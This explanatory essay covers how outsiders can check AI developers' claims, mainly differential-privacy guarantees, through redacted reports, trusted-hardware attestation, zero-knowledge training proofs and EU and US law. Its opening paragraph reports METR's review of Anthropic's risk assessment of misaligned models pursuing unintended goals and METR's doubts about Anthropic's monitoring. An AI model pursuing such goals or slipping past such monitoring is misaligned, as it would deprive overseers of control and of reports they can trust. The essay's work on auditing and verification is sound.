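The first claim was that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developer did not intend) was low. METR reviewed the relevant section of Anthropic's risk report in October and concluded that the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. METR had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The public version of the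 report left out some examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring, so someone with only that version would have trusted the monitoring too much.

In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because it might help other developers speed up. That reason may be sound, but readers could not see the main grounds for the estimate. Private access was still useful, because METR also found that Anthropic's own August report had understated the acceleration.

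The public is in a similar position with Galois's audits of the census software. But redaction should do less harm to a formal privacy claim than to a broad judgement about risk, because a developer can publish ε, δ, the noise multiplier and the number of updates without revealing any training data. Dwork and colleagues point out that a company must already know its ε and that disclosing it does not weaken anyone's privacy. Auditors would then need private access mainly to confirm that the training run matched the published settings.

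### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory designed to stop the computer's owner from reading or changing it. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key built in by the manufacturer. An outsider who has the public source code can build the program, calculate its fingerprint and compare it with the signed one. This process is called remote attestation.

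Google uses it in the newer Gboard system. A phone encrypts its data so that only approved programs running in sealed memory can decrypt it, and those programs include the step that adds noise. This gives users better evidence of what Google's servers do than a promise would. It also takes far less computation than cryptographic proof, because the program runs on ordinary processors at close to normal speed.

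Attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program is correct. If the code contains the wrong noise formula, the chip will still sign the code's fingerprint. Users also have to trust the manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted signing keys from recent Intel and AMD systems using cheap equipment attached to the memory. Someone with such a key can forge an attestation. An AI company that runs its own data centre has physical access to the machines, and it may be the party that outsiders are trying to check.

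### Cryptographic proof of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, applied this to DP-SGD. Their method has five steps:

1. The developer announces the ε and δ, and agrees the training settings with an auditor.
2. The developer commits to the training data. The commitment works like a sealed envelope: the auditor cannot read the data, and the developer can no longer change them.
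3. The developer commits to a secret random number k, and the auditor replies with a random number r. The program combines them, bit by bit, into the seed s = k ⊕ r, which determines all the randomness in training.
4. The developer trains the model and proves that every update clipped the gradients, added the right noise and otherwise followed the agreed program.
5. The auditor calculates ε from the settings with public accounting software.

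The third step stops the developer from training many times with different seeds and keeping the run where the noise happened to do the least damage. Neither side can control the seed, and only the developer knows it, so the auditor cannot subtract the noise.

A privacy audit can only refute a claimed ε, whereas this method supports the claim itself. The researchers tested it on the CIFAR-10 pictures, using two rented machines:

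| Running time | Accuracy | Certified ε (δ = 1 in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 80% | 0.18 |
| 25 hours | 88% | 0.28 |
| 100 hours | 91% | 0.55 |

The certificate has gaps. The private training covered only a simple final model, not the network that supplied its image features, which had been trained earlier on public pictures. The proof starts from the committed data, so it cannot detect whether the developer had already copied one person's information into many records. Shamsabadi and colleagues also leave the correctness of the privacy accounting outside the proof.

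The demonstration shuffled the data, but its privacy accounting assumed random sampling. Chua and colleagues found the same mismatch in ordinary private training, and here the cryptography would certify a training run that has it. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge the difference and say that switching to random sampling would add almost no overhead.

Scale is the bigger obstacle. In the experiment, proving the gradient for one picture with 4,096 features took about 1.5 seconds. VaultGemma's training used about 52 billion example gradients. At 1.5 seconds each, the proofs would take about 2,500 years on one pair of machines. More machines would shorten that, but each proof would take longer because VaultGemma's gradients are far more complicated than the one in the experiment.

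Later systems have made some parts more efficient. One design proves each private update separately and merges the proofs into a certificate that stays the same size however long training lasts. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several others. Kaizen, which proves ordinary training without privacy noise, needs about 15 minutes per update for an image network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 100,000 updates would take nearly three years.

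Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by not proving the training. The developer commits to a finished language model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves the model's scores on them. Liang and colleagues estimate that each proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. They added up separate timings for the main operations on artificial inputs, so they have not yet timed a complete proof for a real model.

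Such a proof cannot establish an ε, because it does not cover how the developer trained the model. It could still help with privacy audits. If an auditor planted 1,000 canaries, the developer could prove the hidden model's score on each one in about 17 hours, assuming a minute per proof. The developer could not secretly swap in a less leaky model for the test, but the auditor would still need evidence that the right canaries were in the training data.

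### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, which gives developers a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explained in *Opinion 28/2024* that a model trained on personal data can qualify as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract training data about a person directly from the model or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

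The Board expects regulators to decide case by case, and the developer has to supply the evidence. That evidence can include how the developer selected and cleaned the data, the results of attacks on the model, and the use of techniques such as differential privacy. If the documents do not show that the protection works, a regulator can find that the developer has breached the GDPR's accountability rule.

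The Opinion does not set an acceptable ε, and a small ε would not be enough to establish anonymity, because the legal test covers a person's data wherever they appear, while VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time. Under the Board's test, a regulator could reasonably reject a claim of anonymity if a model reproduced a frequently copied page about someone, even if the model's privacy proof was correct.

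A later ruling may complicate the test. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal data for every recipient, because some recipients have no realistic way to identify anyone. The case was not about AI, but by similar reasoning a model might count as anonymous for one holder and not for another. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but it does not require them to publish a privacy budget.

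The United States has no general test like the Board's. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, including about privacy. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures after accusing the company of misleading them. A false ε could presumably count as deception, but a regulator would first have to find out that it was false. Dwork and colleagues wanted compulsory disclosure partly because a vague promise carries less legal risk than a precise one. Khanna and colleagues reported in 2024 that security officers in the government tended to stay with weaker, approved methods because no authority had officially approved differential privacy.

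### Where the census differs

The Census Bureau must publish detailed counts while keeping people's answers confidential. An AI company has no general duty to publish its model or explain how it works, so it can avoid awkward questions by releasing less.

Phillips used a freedom-of-information request and a lawsuit to press the Bureau for the noisy measurements, but nobody can file such a request with a private AI developer. The Bureau also published its code, its settings and several rounds of test data, and it answered objections in public. An AI company may regard the same kind of material as trade secrets, and its training data may contain other people's private or copyrighted text that it could not publish.

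A record is easier to define in the census, where each person should appear once, than in data scraped from the web. A company that scraped the web has no list of the people whose data it collected, and most of them do not know that its choice of ε affects their privacy. They have no equivalent of the state demographers and tribal governments that tested the Bureau's demonstration files.

There may also be less time to check an AI system. Census data users had about 20 months between the first demonstration data and the final settings. A company may replace a model within months, and a proof or audit of one version does not automatically cover the next. Checks therefore have to be practical to repeat, which favours published settings, automated tests of the code and attestation over a review that takes a year.

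A company that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it when someone finds a fault, which is an advantage over the Bureau, which cannot recall a published table. The company loses this advantage once it releases the model for anyone to download, as Google did with VaultGemma.
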